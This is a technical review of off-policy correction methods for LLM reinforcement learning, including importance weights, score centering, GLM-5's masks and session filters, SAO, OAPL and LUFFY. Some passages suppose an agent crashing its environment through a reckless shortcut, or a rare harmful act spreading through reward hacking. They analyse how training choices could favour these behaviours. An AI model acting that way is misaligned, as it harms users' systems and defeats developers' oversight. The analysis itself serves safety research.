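Importance weights can remove drift. The exact correction uses a sequence-level weight, the product of the ratios π/μ for all tokens in an answer, so its variance grows exponentially with length. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this variance when the token ratios are independent. If each ratio has a variance of 0.01, which typically puts it about 10% away from 1, the variance of the sequence weight is 1.7 after 100 tokens and about 21,000 after 1,000.

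Thresholds on sequence weights create another bias. A cutoff that keeps short answers can reject long ones even if the two policies agree equally well per token in both. In the verl documentation, Li warns that the model then learns mainly from short answers.

A token-level weight avoids this variance, but it doesn't correct for how often the sampler reaches the prefix or how it continues the answer after the token. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show that the result is an unbiased gradient for a different objective. In effect, that objective assumes that one token comes from the trainer's policy and all the tokens before and after it come from the sampler.

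*FlashREINFORCE* (2026) bounds the gap between that objective and the true expected reward by 2A(Σε)², where A is the largest possible advantage and the sum runs over token positions. At each position, ε is the largest total variation distance (half the summed absolute differences in probability) between the two policies. With A = 1 and ε = 0.001 throughout, the bound is 0.02 for an answer of 100 tokens. For 1,000 tokens it is 2, which is too large to be useful for a reward between 0 and 1.

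Researchers disagree about whether token-level or sequence-level weights are better. Li and Liu (2025) favour truncated sequence weights. They argue that token-level bias is tolerable when it comes only from controlled parameter updates, but not when the mismatch is large and has several causes. Zheng, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, defend the token-level objective as an approximation that improves as staleness and numerical discrepancy shrink.

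Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that the worst-case bounds overstate the damage from quantization. On long answers, the log-probability gap added up to 8.9 nats, so a full sequence weight would have differed from 1 by a factor of about 7,300. Yet after score centering (described below) removed the drift, they could not distinguish the remaining bias from ordinary gradient noise. The answers had at most 377 tokens, however, so this result may not hold for long reasoning or agent sessions.

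Zhang and colleagues propose a compromise that weights each token by the product of the ratios up to and including it. They prove that this is unbiased and has less variance than the full sequence weight. The proof requires the true advantage of each token, but their practical algorithm gives every token the reward of the finished answer. Because the sampler generated the rest of that answer, this reintroduces some bias.

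### What each correction removes and leaves

Truncated importance sampling, as Li and colleagues apply it, caps each token's weight at 2. This removes the whole error in the choice of token at prefixes where every ratio is below 2, but leaves some drift elsewhere. For example, if the trainer asks permission 50% of the time and an old sampler 10%, the ratio for asking is 5, which truncation reduces to 2. The average score is then −0.4 without correction and −0.15 with truncated weights, so over a third of the drift remains.

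Score centering, which Marek and Ryabinin introduced, subtracts the sampler's average score from the score of each sampled token. This makes the average score zero, so there is no drift. Unlike an importance weight, the subtracted term does not depend on which token the sampler drew, so it can't produce extreme values. Calculating the average requires the sampler's probabilities for tokens it did not draw. Storing them for a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens would take too much memory, so Marek and Ryabinin record the probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens and estimate the rest from the trainer. This worked as well as the full calculation in all their tests.

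Score centering does not correct the covariance, which is still taken under the sampler. With two possible tokens, one of which has probability μ under the sampler and π under the trainer, the centered update is μ(1 − μ) times the difference in the tokens' advantages, whereas the on-policy update is π(1 − π) times that difference. If μ is 40% and π is 50%, the factors are close, at 0.24 and 0.25, but they can differ greatly when the policies are far apart.

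Developers can combine the two methods by subtracting the average of the weighted scores. Han and Hu show that this is needed when training uses truncated token-level weights, because subtracting the group's average reward generally leaves a bias. With sequence-level weights, subtracting the group's average reward is enough, and also subtracting the average of the weighted scores adds nothing.

The effect of PPO's clip depends on its reference policy. If the reference is the trainer just before each batch, every ratio starts at 1 no matter how old the data are. The clip then limits how far the trainer moves within the batch but corrects neither the lag nor the discrepancy. If the reference is the training program with the sampler's parameters, the clip limits the effect of the lag but not the drift caused by the discrepancy.

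### Forty steps of arithmetic

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, open models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. Each step used 64 problems with eight answers per problem, and each answer received a reward of +1 or −1. Training lasted 40 steps, and they ran nearly every configuration on these two models three times.

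The quantized sampler used 8-bit numbers but received new parameters after every step. The stale sampler used normal precision but was scheduled to receive new parameters only every 64 steps, so it kept the initial parameters for all of a 40-step run unless a correction triggered an earlier update.

They measured accuracy on 64 separate problems, again with eight answers each. They also measured the distance from on-policy training, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities of the two trained models. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. A distance of 1 is the typical gap between two independent on-policy runs. The table gives the results for the smaller model after 40 steps.

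| Correction | Quantized: distance | Quantized: accuracy | Stale: distance | Stale: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain gradient) | 12.7 | 26.4% | 345 | 0.2% |
| PPO, reference before each batch | 14.3 | 26.2% | 699 | 0.0% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 0.74 | 43.2% | 4.5 | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 0.80 | 46.5% | 31.7 | 12.2% |
| Importance sampling with centering | 1.11 | 46.0% | 2.1 | 32.0% |

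The model's accuracy started at 8.2%, and on-policy training raised it to 46.5%. With the quantized sampler, score centering matched on-policy training, so removing the drift was enough. With the stale sampler, score centering raised accuracy by only four points, while the combined method reached 32.0%, still well short of on-policy training. The plain gradient erased nearly all of the model's initial ability.

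Marek and Ryabinin found the same pattern for score centering and importance sampling, and they also tested a 30-billion-parameter model with quantized samplers. Training with the plain gradient was stable for 800 steps under mild 8-bit quantization, but collapsed within 200 steps when they also stored the sampler's memory of earlier tokens in 4 bits. In their harshest setting, score centering reached 30% training accuracy, truncated importance sampling 12%, and every other method less than 5%. So quantization is not always harmful, and the plain gradient's poor result on the small model may not be typical of 8-bit sampling.

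PPO with a stale sampler worked in Marek and Ryabinin's tests but failed in those of Li and colleagues, who attribute the difference to the reference policy. This is plausible, although Li and colleagues tested the sampler's parameters as a reference only inside their own combined method. Their explanation fits the quantized case less well. PPO with a quantized sampler collapsed in Marek and Ryabinin's tests, even though they computed its ratios from the sampler's recorded probabilities, which include the numerical discrepancy.

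### How the lag feeds itself

Score centering fails with a stale sampler because the error it leaves makes the lag larger. Suppose a bad token has a 50% chance under the old sampler, but the trainer has already reduced it to 5%. On-policy training would push it down further with a factor of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The centered update uses 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, about five times as much. This pushes the trainer further from the sampler, and the next batch contains the bad token as often as before.

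Truncated importance weights give exactly the right update in this example. The bad token's weight is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and the good token's is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, just below the cap, so neither is truncated. If the trainer's and sampler's probabilities differed more on a token that the sampler rarely produces, the cap would start to reduce that token's weight.

Li and colleagues describe the loop with a simple recursion. Let Δ be the total change in the parameters since the sampler last received them, g the on-policy gradient and η the learning rate. To first order, the remaining bias is −MΔ, where the matrix M depends on the correction, so each step gives

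Δ_next ≈ Δ + η(g − MΔ).

In directions where M has a negative eigenvalue, the bias adds to the movement that caused it, so the movement grows faster than it would in on-policy training until the sampler receives new parameters.

Several measurements support this account. Halving the learning rate left the curves unchanged when plotted against the learning rate times the number of steps, as the recursion predicts. The extra movement under score centering grew faster than linearly, which a constant bias would not explain. By step 40, the bias was 2.5 times the gradient noise under score centering but stayed within the noise under importance sampling. The formula predicted the direction of the bias only roughly, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.55 (1 is perfect agreement). It also breaks down once the lag is large.

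### The threshold at half the effective sample size

Importance weights can interrupt the loop only while they remain reasonably even. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the effective sample size of the token weights fell below half the batch at step 11, the same step at which the importance-sampling run began to move away from on-policy training. Its distance was 152 by step 30, and its final accuracy was 0.5%, down from 33.4% before training.

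If the lags followed a normal distribution, the effective sample size would have fallen below half at step 14. It fell below half earlier because a few tokens had very large ratios, which raise the sum of squared weights much more than they raise the average lag. A monitor that tracks only the average lag would therefore warn too late.

Huang and colleagues saw a similar sequence in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics with rollouts up to ten updates old. The effective sample size collapsed first, then the KL divergence between sampler and trainer rose sharply and accuracy dropped. As a remedy, they lower the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the effective sample size. The two studies support using effective sample size as an early warning of collapse, but the value of one half comes from a single model and task, so it is better treated as a rule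 of thumb.

Li and colleagues' method, the discrepancy-lag correction (DLC), treats each part of the gap separately. It weights each token by π/π_old and clips this ratio as PPO does, with the sampler's parameters as the reference. It then subtracts the sampler's average of the weighted scores, which removes the drift caused by the numerical discrepancy. When the effective sample size of the ratios falls below half the batch, it copies the trainer's parameters to the sampler, which resets the lag to zero.

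On the smaller model with a stale sampler, DLC reached 31.7% and importance sampling with centering reached 32.0%, a difference of fewer than two answers out of 512. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, DLC reached 51.9%, compared with 57.6% for on-policy training and 15.9% for score centering. Truncated importance sampling with the same rule for copying parameters averaged 36.6%, because one of its three runs collapsed. On an 8-billion-parameter model, with a single run of each method, DLC reached 49.6% and importance sampling with centering 51.8%. These results therefore give little support to the claim that DLC's elaborate weighting beats the simpler combination of importance sampling and centering.

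The results were better in a more realistic asynchronous setup, where the sampler received new parameters after every step and was never more than four versions behind. There, single runs on the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 55.9% with DLC, 52.9% with truncated importance sampling and 56.8% with on-policy training, while the plain gradient still fell to zero.

DLC is also slow. With a stale sampler, a step took 113 seconds, compared with 50 for on-policy training, although about 19 of the 113 seconds came from a redundant calculation. Generating answers took only 6.5 seconds of the on-policy step, so asynchrony could save little time. It could save more in long agent sessions.

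### Collapses that the distance measure missed

Li and colleagues also ran DLC without copying new parameters to the sampler. Two of the three runs on the 1.7-billion-parameter model ended with lower accuracy than they started with, and their answers were only about 26 tokens long. Yet the measured distance between these two runs and on-policy training remained as small as the distance between two on-policy runs.

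They had measured the distance on prefixes written by the initial model, as the stale sampler's are. The collapsed models still behaved normally on those prefixes, and the change appeared only in text that the trainer itself wrote. In the trainer's own answers, Li and colleagues found that about 90% of the divergence from the initial model came from tokens to which the initial model gave a probability below 0.001, compared with at most 14% before the collapses. Weighting, centering and clipping act only on prefixes that the sampler reaches, so they cannot correct behaviour that begins on other prefixes.

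Two models can also solve about the same share of arithmetic problems while differing greatly in how they write. In the single runs on the 8-billion-parameter model, score centering reached 51.4% accuracy, slightly more than DLC, but its distance from on-policy training was 89, compared with 3.1 for DLC.

Li and colleagues measured arithmetic accuracy, distance from on-policy training and the shift towards tokens that the initial model rarely used, but they did not test any safety behaviour. The drift formula gives a reason to expect that centering protects an unrewarded habit, such as asking permission, from the effects of a quantized sampler. Confirming this would require counting how often the model asks.

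A low rate of some harmful act would also have to be measured directly. If the act occurs only after text that the old sampler rarely generates, the distance on the sampler's prefixes could stay small while the act becomes common. Copying the new parameters to the sampler brings such text back into the data, and a reward that penalizes the act can then begin to reduce it.

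## Rollouts written by several checkpoints: GLM-5 and GLM-5.2

Each rollout in the stale-sampler experiments came from a single checkpoint, but when developers train agents, the parameters may change several times before a rollout ends. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes this kind of training for an open-weight language model with 744 billion parameters. The model was trained on real software problems, command-line tasks and multi-step searches.

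An agent's rollout is a session in which the model alternates between writing commands and reading their results. Because some sessions last far longer than others, GLM-5's developers use asynchronous training:

1. An inference engine on its own processors generates sessions continuously, with room for more than 1,000 at once.
2. The system stores the exact tokens the engine writes, their probabilities, and the versions of the parameters that produced them.
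3. When enough sessions have finished, the training engine takes them as a batch. It scores each session by its reward minus the average reward for the same task, and updates its parameters.
4. After every K updates, the training engine sends its parameters to the inference engine. Sessions in progress continue under the new version.
5. The developers then reset the optimizer, because a new sampler changes the optimization problem.

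A session that starts under version 100 and continues through two of these transfers contains tokens from three checkpoints. Importance weights are still well defined for it, because each token's behaviour policy is the checkpoint that generated it, and the engine recorded the token's probability at the time.

### Why the old probabilities go missing

GLM-5's developers also train the model on mathematics, science and coding problems, without asynchronous sampling, and here they correct the numerical discrepancy and the policy lag separately. They drop tokens whose discrepancy ratio π_old/μ is outside the range from 0.5 to 2, and apply PPO's clip to the lag ratio π/π_old. As before, π_old is the probability that the training program computes with the sampler's parameters.

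Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, explain why the two ratios need different limits. Numerical errors are equally undesirable in either direction, so the limits on the ratio that measures them should be symmetrical around 1. The limit on the ratio that measures lag controls how far the policy moves in one update, so it should depend on whether the advantage is positive or negative.

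In asynchronous training, π_old is often unavailable. By the time a session reaches the trainer, the trainer's parameters have changed, and computing π_old would require reloading every version that generated part of the session. The GLM-5 team considers this infeasible. A single copy of the model takes about 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

Some pipelines substitute a later version that the trainer still has. Take the earlier token with μ = 0.20, π_old = 0.21 and π = 0.30, and suppose the later version gives it 0.27. The product of the two ratios is still 1.5, but the factors have changed:

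| | Discrepancy ratio | Lag ratio |
|---|---|---|
| With the true π_old (0.21) | 1.05 | 1.43 |
| With the later version (0.27) | 1.35 | 1.11 |

GLM-5's clip for reasoning tasks has an upper limit of 1.28. If the token has a positive advantage, clipping on the true lag ratio would block its update, but clipping on the substitute allows it. A tight limit on the discrepancy would drop the token as if it were a numerical error, even though the two programs nearly agree.

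Interpolating between μ and π to get a stand-in for π_old doesn't help either. At the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, both ratios equal the square root of π/μ, so limiting either one to 1.2 is the same as limiting π/μ to 1.44.

Guan and colleagues compare three ways to get the exact value: storing old parameters, running a separate model for the calculation, and interrupting the sessions before each update to compute the probabilities. They also test an approximation that uses a moving average of the trainer's recent parameters. In their experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model, the sampler was at most three versions behind. On in-store service tasks, the average success rate was 34.6% with exact values, 33.4% with the moving average and 18.3% with the later version. On retail tasks, the rates were much closer, at 69.7%, 67.8% and 65.4%. Storing old parameters took 76 gigabytes of memory,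 compared with 15 for the moving average.

### A mask on both sides

GLM-5's developers give up the split and use only the total ratio w = π/μ, with μ taken from the engine's records. Each token contributes

f(w) × adv × ∇log π,

where f(w) equals w if w lies between 1 − ε_low and 1 + ε_high, and 0 otherwise. They accept "a controlled degree of off-policy bias" in exchange for not having to track old versions. Part of that bias is the usual one of token-level weights, which ignore how often the sampler reaches the prefix. The mask adds more, because it drops tokens that PPO's clip would keep:

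| Token whose ratio is outside the range | PPO's clip | GLM-5's mask |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage, now much more likely | Drops it | Drops it |
| Positive advantage, now much less likely | Keeps it | Drops it |
| Negative advantage, now much more likely | Keeps it | Drops it |
| Negative advantage, now much less likely | Drops it | Drops it |

The two updates that only PPO keeps would move the token's probability back towards the sampler's. Suppose the sampler asked permission 50% of the time, the trainer now asks 10% of the time, and asking takes a single token. In old sessions where asking preceded a success, PPO would still learn from that token with a weight of 0.2, while a mask with a lower limit of 0.7, for example, would exclude it. For the harmful act whose probability rose from 0.001 to 0.05, the weight is 50. PPO would strongly reduce the act's probability whenever its advantage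 was negative, while the mask would drop the update.

Fresh samples repair some of this, because once the sampler has the new parameters, the ratios return to about 1 and every token contributes to the gradient again. The harmful act is then common in the data, so training has many examples to penalise. Requests for permission have become rare, so there is less evidence in their favour. The mask therefore poses a greater risk when a safe habit is disappearing than when a harmful act is spreading. This conclusion follows from the formula, and GLM-5's developers did not test it.

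Improbable tokens also leave the range more easily. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) derives that the variance of the ratio grows rapidly as a token's probability falls, so clipping affects these tokens most. Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2025) found that GRPO clips more tokens as the data get older, and that many of them are tokens where the model was uncertain and the choice mattered for the reasoning. When they trained without clipping on data 256 updates old, accuracy was at first higher than with clipping, and sometimes as high as in on-policy training, so the clipped tokens evidently contained useful information. Accuracy later collapsed. Their method, M2PO, masks the most extreme tokens only until the second moment of the batch's importance weights falls below a threshold, and it stayed stable on equally old data.

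Some limit seems necessary. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on data up to 32 updates old. Clipped training matched on-policy accuracy, while using unclipped weights or no weights lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 6.3 percentage points. Researchers disagree about which tokens to limit. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces collapse to tokens with a negative advantage that the trainer has already made much less likely. PPO's clip already drops those tokens, so a mask on all four kinds may be broader than stability requires. *Stale but Stable* (2026) instead tightens the clip as the data get older. *K2-Horizon* (2026) compares each token's probability with its probability under the version that wrote it and caps the ratio at 2, so the harmful act would have a weight of 2 instead of 0.

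### Sessions that never reach the trainer

GLM-5's developers also discard a whole session when w′ − w₀ exceeds a threshold τ, where w₀ is the oldest version that wrote part of the session and w′ is the current version. They also exclude sessions that ended because the environment crashed. If more than half of a task's group remains, they repeat valid sessions to fill the gaps. Otherwise, they drop the group.

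Each of these filters changes the behaviour policy. If a session y survives with probability k(y), the training data follow μ(y) k(y), rescaled to sum to 1. The recorded probabilities give only μ(y), so importance weights computed from them cannot correct for the filter. If k(y) is zero for some kind of session, the support condition fails for those sessions, even if the sampler produces them regularly.

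The version rule is most likely to discard long sessions. Suppose τ is 8 and a session contains equal numbers of tokens from versions 100 to 108. When the trainer reaches version 109, the average token is only five versions old, but the rule discards the whole session because its first tokens are nine versions old.

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on what such a rule selects. It splits a rollout's age into the updates that happen while the model is writing the rollout and those that happen while the rollout waits for the trainer. Mathematics problems with lower accuracy tended to have older rollouts, so filtering by age can disproportionately remove harder problems. The paper's method, PACE, counts waiting time in full, but counts writing time only to the extent that the model's probabilities for the text already written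 have changed.

The table gives their average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter model answered directly, and the 4-billion-parameter model could run code.

| Training | 8B, direct answers | 4B, running code |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous, no filter | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| Asynchronous, filter on age | 39.2% | 45.8% |
| Asynchronous, PACE | 41.3% | 47.9% |

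Filtering on age was much better than no filter, so GLM-5's developers had good reason to discard old sessions. Adjusting for what had actually changed gained another two points. The age filter in this experiment used average age and removed only surplus rollouts, so we can infer little from the results about the size of any bias in GLM-5.

The version rule may also work against careful behaviour, though this too is an inference. Asking permission or running extra checks takes time, so careful sessions may go stale more often. In the earlier example, the three answers were asking and succeeding (25%), succeeding without asking (25%), and failing (50%). If the filter removes half of the sessions that ask, the three answers make up 14%, 29% and 57% of the remaining data, and the average reward is 0.43. The push towards asking is then 0.14 × 0.57 = 0.08, while the push towards succeeding without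 asking is 0.16. Without the filter, the two would be equal. The bias also disappears if careful sessions are no longer than careless ones.

Excluding crashes is sensible when the model didn't cause them, which is the case the developers had in mind. But an agent can also crash its environment by filling the disk or stopping a process it shouldn't. Suppose a reckless shortcut causes a crash in 40% of attempts and solves the task in 80% of the others, while a careful method never causes a crash and solves 60%. If crashes count as failures, the shortcut succeeds 48% of the time and training favours the careful method. If the filter removes crashes, the shortcut appears to succeed 80% of the time and training favours it. The developers record the reason for each failure, so whether training favours the shortcut depends on how well those records distinguish a faulty environment from one that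 the agent broke.

Padding mainly adds noise. If three of eight sessions crash and the developers repeat three of the remaining five, the group has an effective sample size of 64/14, or about 4.6. If a repeated session contains a rare act, that act counts twice.

*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) adopts GLM-5's mask but relaxes the version rule by keeping long sessions and removing only their stale tokens from the gradient. The model's developers also generate several batches' worth of sessions before the first update, because short sessions finish first and would otherwise dominate the early data.

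### One session per task

GLM-5's successor, GLM-5.2, used a revised method in its agent training. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, SAO, which keeps the two-sided mask but no longer groups sessions. In GRPO, finished sessions go stale while they wait for the slowest session in their group. SAO runs one session per task and trains on it as soon as it ends.

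Because SAO has no group to average over, it uses the same kind of baseline as PPO, a second network (the value model) that predicts the reward. SAO updates the value model twice for every policy update and keeps its attention layers fixed, because training them made the value model unstable. It skips text returned by the environment when it calculates advantages.

Hou and colleagues ran their comparisons on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model than GLM-5.2. Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, and a method with a value model but no two-sided mask collapsed after about 90. GRPO with the mask was stable, as was SAO, which trained for about 1,000 steps. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the base model scored 23.0%, GRPO with the mask 27.0% and SAO 29.8%. On BeyondAIME, a mathematics benchmark, ordinary GRPO scored 54.8% before it collapsed, GRPO with the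 mask 70.8% and SAO 74.8%. The mask accounted for 16 of the 20 points gained there, and changing to single sessions added the other four.

The mask kept tokens with ratios between 0.2 and 4 in the coding runs, and between 0.7 and 6 in the mathematics runs. A token could therefore become up to four times as likely in coding, or six times in mathematics, before the mask dropped it. But in mathematics the mask also dropped any token that had lost more than 30% of its probability.

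SAO should weaken two of the biases described above. Quick sessions no longer become stale while waiting for slow ones, and there are no incomplete groups to pad. An accurate value model would also make the average advantage at each prefix zero. This would remove the drift towards or away from the sampler, although masking tokens can bring some of it back. But a long session still spans many model versions, and the mask still selects tokens by how much their probability has changed.

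### Changing the objective instead

Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, take the opposite approach. Their method, OAPL, has no importance weights, clipping or masks. It starts from an objective that maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the sampler μ. The best policy for this objective is known exactly:

π*(y) = μ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

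where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives

β log[π*(y)/μ(y)] = r(y) − V, with V = β log Z.

OAPL estimates V from a group of answers and trains the policy to minimize the squared difference between the two sides. If V is exact, π* minimizes this error no matter which policy wrote the answers, provided they cover everything the sampler might write.

In theory, this objective preserves a habit that doesn't affect the reward. Two answers with the same reward have their probabilities scaled by the same factor, exp(r/β), so the ratio between them stays the same as in the sampler. With the three answers above and β = 1, the optimum is 37% asking and succeeding, 37% succeeding without asking, and 27% failing, so the model still asks in half of its successes. Real training adjusts shared parameters using only a few answers per prompt, so it may not reach this optimum.

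Ritter and colleagues tested OAPL on code with a 14-billion-parameter model. They generated a fixed set of answers, trained on it for about 400 updates without refreshing the sampler, and then repeated the process with new answers. They report a lag of more than 400 gradient steps. The resulting model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which was trained from the same starting point with a version of GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 samples, compared with 650,000 for DeepCoder. On competition mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter model, OAPL with the sampler refreshed every 50 updates beat GRPO with importance weights, which trained on data at most one update old. OAPL training also remained stable when the sampler was refreshed every 100 updates.

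These are strong results for old data, but they don't cover rollouts written by several checkpoints, as in GLM-5. OAPL empties its store of rollouts whenever the sampler receives new parameters, so all the data in it come from one checkpoint.

### Why ignoring the weights can be cautious

Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, explain why such methods work. OAPL reaches π* only if its estimate of V is exact. In general, the ratio ρ = π(y)/μ(y) at the optimum satisfies

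log ρ + τρ = A/β,

where A is the estimated advantage and the constant τ (unrelated to GLM-5's threshold) makes the probabilities sum to 1. If τ is 0, ρ grows exponentially with the advantage, as in the formula for π*. If τ is positive, ρ grows much more slowly, which Sakhi and colleagues call pessimism. If τ is negative, ρ grows even faster than exponentially, and small errors in the advantage can have very large effects.

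The baseline determines whether τ is positive or negative. Sakhi and colleagues prove that estimating V from a finite group with OAPL's formula generally makes τ negative. Ritter and colleagues avoided this in practice by using a much larger β to estimate V than in the rest of the loss, which moves the baseline close to the group's average reward and makes τ positive. Sakhi and colleagues propose setting the advantage to the reward minus the group's average reward, plus β, which guarantees that τ is at least 1.

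Suppose the sampler produces a harmful act once in 1,000 answers, and the reward for that act is 5β higher than for anything else. The exponential target raises the act's probability to about 13% before the next refresh of the sampler. The pessimistic target that Sakhi and colleagues propose raises it to about 0.45%. Pessimism therefore slows reward hacking that starts from a rare act, although repeated refreshes can still make the act common. It equally slows the spread of a rare safe act that earns more reward.

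In tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, the proposed method remained stable at lags of 32, 128 and 256 updates, while OAPL became unstable. But Sakhi and colleagues gave OAPL the same β in both places, so the comparison supports their theory but doesn't show that OAPL fails when run the way Ritter and colleagues ran it.

### What the experiments measured

The GLM-5 team justifies its mask and filters by training stability and reports no safety measurements for them. Ritter and colleagues measured accuracy in mathematics and code, and Sakhi and colleagues measured accuracy in mathematics and the diversity of the answers. Hou and colleagues added a test of writing style, in which the reward favoured first a cute, then a theatrical, then a classical style, and the model followed each change. This test came closest to tracking a habit, but the reward depended directly on the style, so the test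 cannot show what happens to a habit that doesn't affect the reward.

GLM-5's system already records versions and failure reasons, so its developers could check the filters with little extra work by comparing how often an act occurs in all sessions with how often it occurs in those that reach the trainer. Suppose 10% of sessions are long, and one in 1,000 of these contains a harmful act, compared with one in 10,000 of the rest. The true rate is 1.9 per 10,000 sessions. If the version rule discards 80% of the long sessions, the rate in the training data is only 1.2 per 10,000.

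## A stronger model's solutions mixed into the batch: LUFFY

All the sessions in GLM-5's batches came from versions of the model being trained, so they could contain only solutions that model could find. A model learns nothing from GRPO on a problem it never solves, because when all eight answers in a group fail, the average reward and every advantage are 0, and the group contributes no gradient. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 0.8% chance of at least one success in a group of eight.

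Developers can fill this gap with a solution from a stronger model. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this called LUFFY. Yan and colleagues collected about 45,000 mathematics problems, each with a solution by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and kept only solutions whose final answer was correct. Each training group contains seven of the model's own rollouts and one of these outside solutions. A correct final answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on harder problems, its reward collapsed to zero with on-policy training but rose steadily with LUFFY.

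### The outside solution in the group average

LUFFY's basic algorithm, mixed-policy GRPO, averages the rewards of all eight answers. With seven failures and one outside success, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The normalised advantages are +2.65 for the outside solution and −0.38 for each failure. Yan and colleagues did not divide by the standard deviation in their experiments, so their advantages were +0.875 and −0.125.

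If k of the model's seven rollouts succeed, the outside solution's advantage is (7 − k)/8. Imitation is therefore strongest when all seven fail and stops when all seven succeed.

The outside solution also changes the advantages of the model's own rollouts. Seven failed rollouts on their own would each have an advantage of 0, but with the outside solution in the group, each has −0.125. Like any constant added to the baseline, this doesn't bias the on-policy part of the gradient, but it adds noise. If the model always fails, training pushes it away from whichever seven failures it happened to sample.

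Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *R3L* that training can become unstable when most attempts in a group fail. Making failed answers less likely frees up probability, which spreads across the whole vocabulary when there are too few successes to absorb it. They therefore multiply the advantages of successful attempts by 3.

### Probabilities set to 1

The importance weight of a token in the outside solution is π/φ, where π is the current policy's probability and φ is the stronger model's. Published solutions usually don't include φ, and the two models may tokenize text differently. Yan and colleagues therefore set φ to 1, which makes the weight equal to π.

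If the stronger model gave a token a probability of 50% and the current policy gives it 40%, the correct weight is 0.8, but LUFFY uses 0.4. The error is largest for tokens to which the stronger model gave a low probability. If the current policy gives a token only 1%, LUFFY's weight is 0.01 and the update from that token is close to zero.

Knowing φ would barely help with the unfamiliar token. If the stronger model gave it a probability of 80%, the correct weight would be 0.0125. On-policy training would hardly ever sample this token, so using the correct weight would remove most of the benefit of adding the outside solution.

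Setting φ to 1 also changes the objective. Since π∇log π = ∇π, the outside part of the update now maximizes the advantage times the sum of π over the outside solution's tokens. That sum is the expected number of tokens the model would match if it guessed each one from the outside text before it. Yan and colleagues say their convergence proof still applies, but it requires φ to be a real probability distribution. A model that gave every token of one solution probability 1 could never write anything else, so the support condition would fail.

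### The shaping function

To strengthen the update for unfamiliar tokens, LUFFY replaces the weight π with

f(π) = π/(π + γ), with γ = 0.1.

By the chain rule, the gradient is

∇f(π) = f′(π) ∇π = [γ/(π + γ)²] × π ∇log π.

Shaping introduces the factor in square brackets. The factor is close to 10 for very improbable tokens, 1 at a probability of about 22%, and 0.08 for tokens the model was already certain to write. The table shows the resulting update to a token's logit when the advantage is 1. Plain imitation means maximizing the log-probability of the outside text.

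| Current probability of the outside token | Plain imitation | Weight π | Shaped weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 1% | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| 10% | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.225 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.069 |
| 90% | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.009 |

LUFFY therefore optimizes two objectives at once. The model's own rollouts still push it towards higher expected reward. The outside solution adds the objective (7 − k)/8 × Σ π/(π + 0.1), where the sum runs over the solution's tokens and training treats the first factor as a constant. This second objective is an imitation score weighted by how often the model fails.

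In *MOER*, Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare LUFFY's objective with those of rival methods and conclude that all are softened forms of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to copy written examples. When they put LUFFY's objective for outside solutions into their own method, the average mathematics score fell only from 49.1 to 48.2.

### Gains over a faulty baseline

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and reported that LUFFY beat every alternative on the average of six mathematics benchmarks. But in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found two software bugs in the SFT baselines. The more serious one, in a widely used training library, kept only the first portion of each batch's gradient. LUFFY's code didn't use that library, so the bug weakened only the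 methods LUFFY was compared with. The table gives the average scores before and after the correction.

| Training | Yan and colleagues | Limozin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy reinforcement learning | 45.5 | not run |
| SFT | 44.1 | 52.2 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 57.0 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 46.3 |

Correct SFT alone beats even the score that Yan and colleagues reported for LUFFY. On Llama 3.1, the gap is far larger. SFT followed by reinforcement learning scores 43.7, while LUFFY scores 14.4. LUFFY's reported advantage on three tests outside mathematics also disappears. Yan and colleagues measured 57.8 for LUFFY against 44.8, while Limozin and colleagues measured 58.0 for LUFFY against 59.9. A shortened version of SFT followed by reinforcement learning, with only 50 reinforcement learning steps, scored 55.6 in mathematics and used about half of LUFFY's compute.

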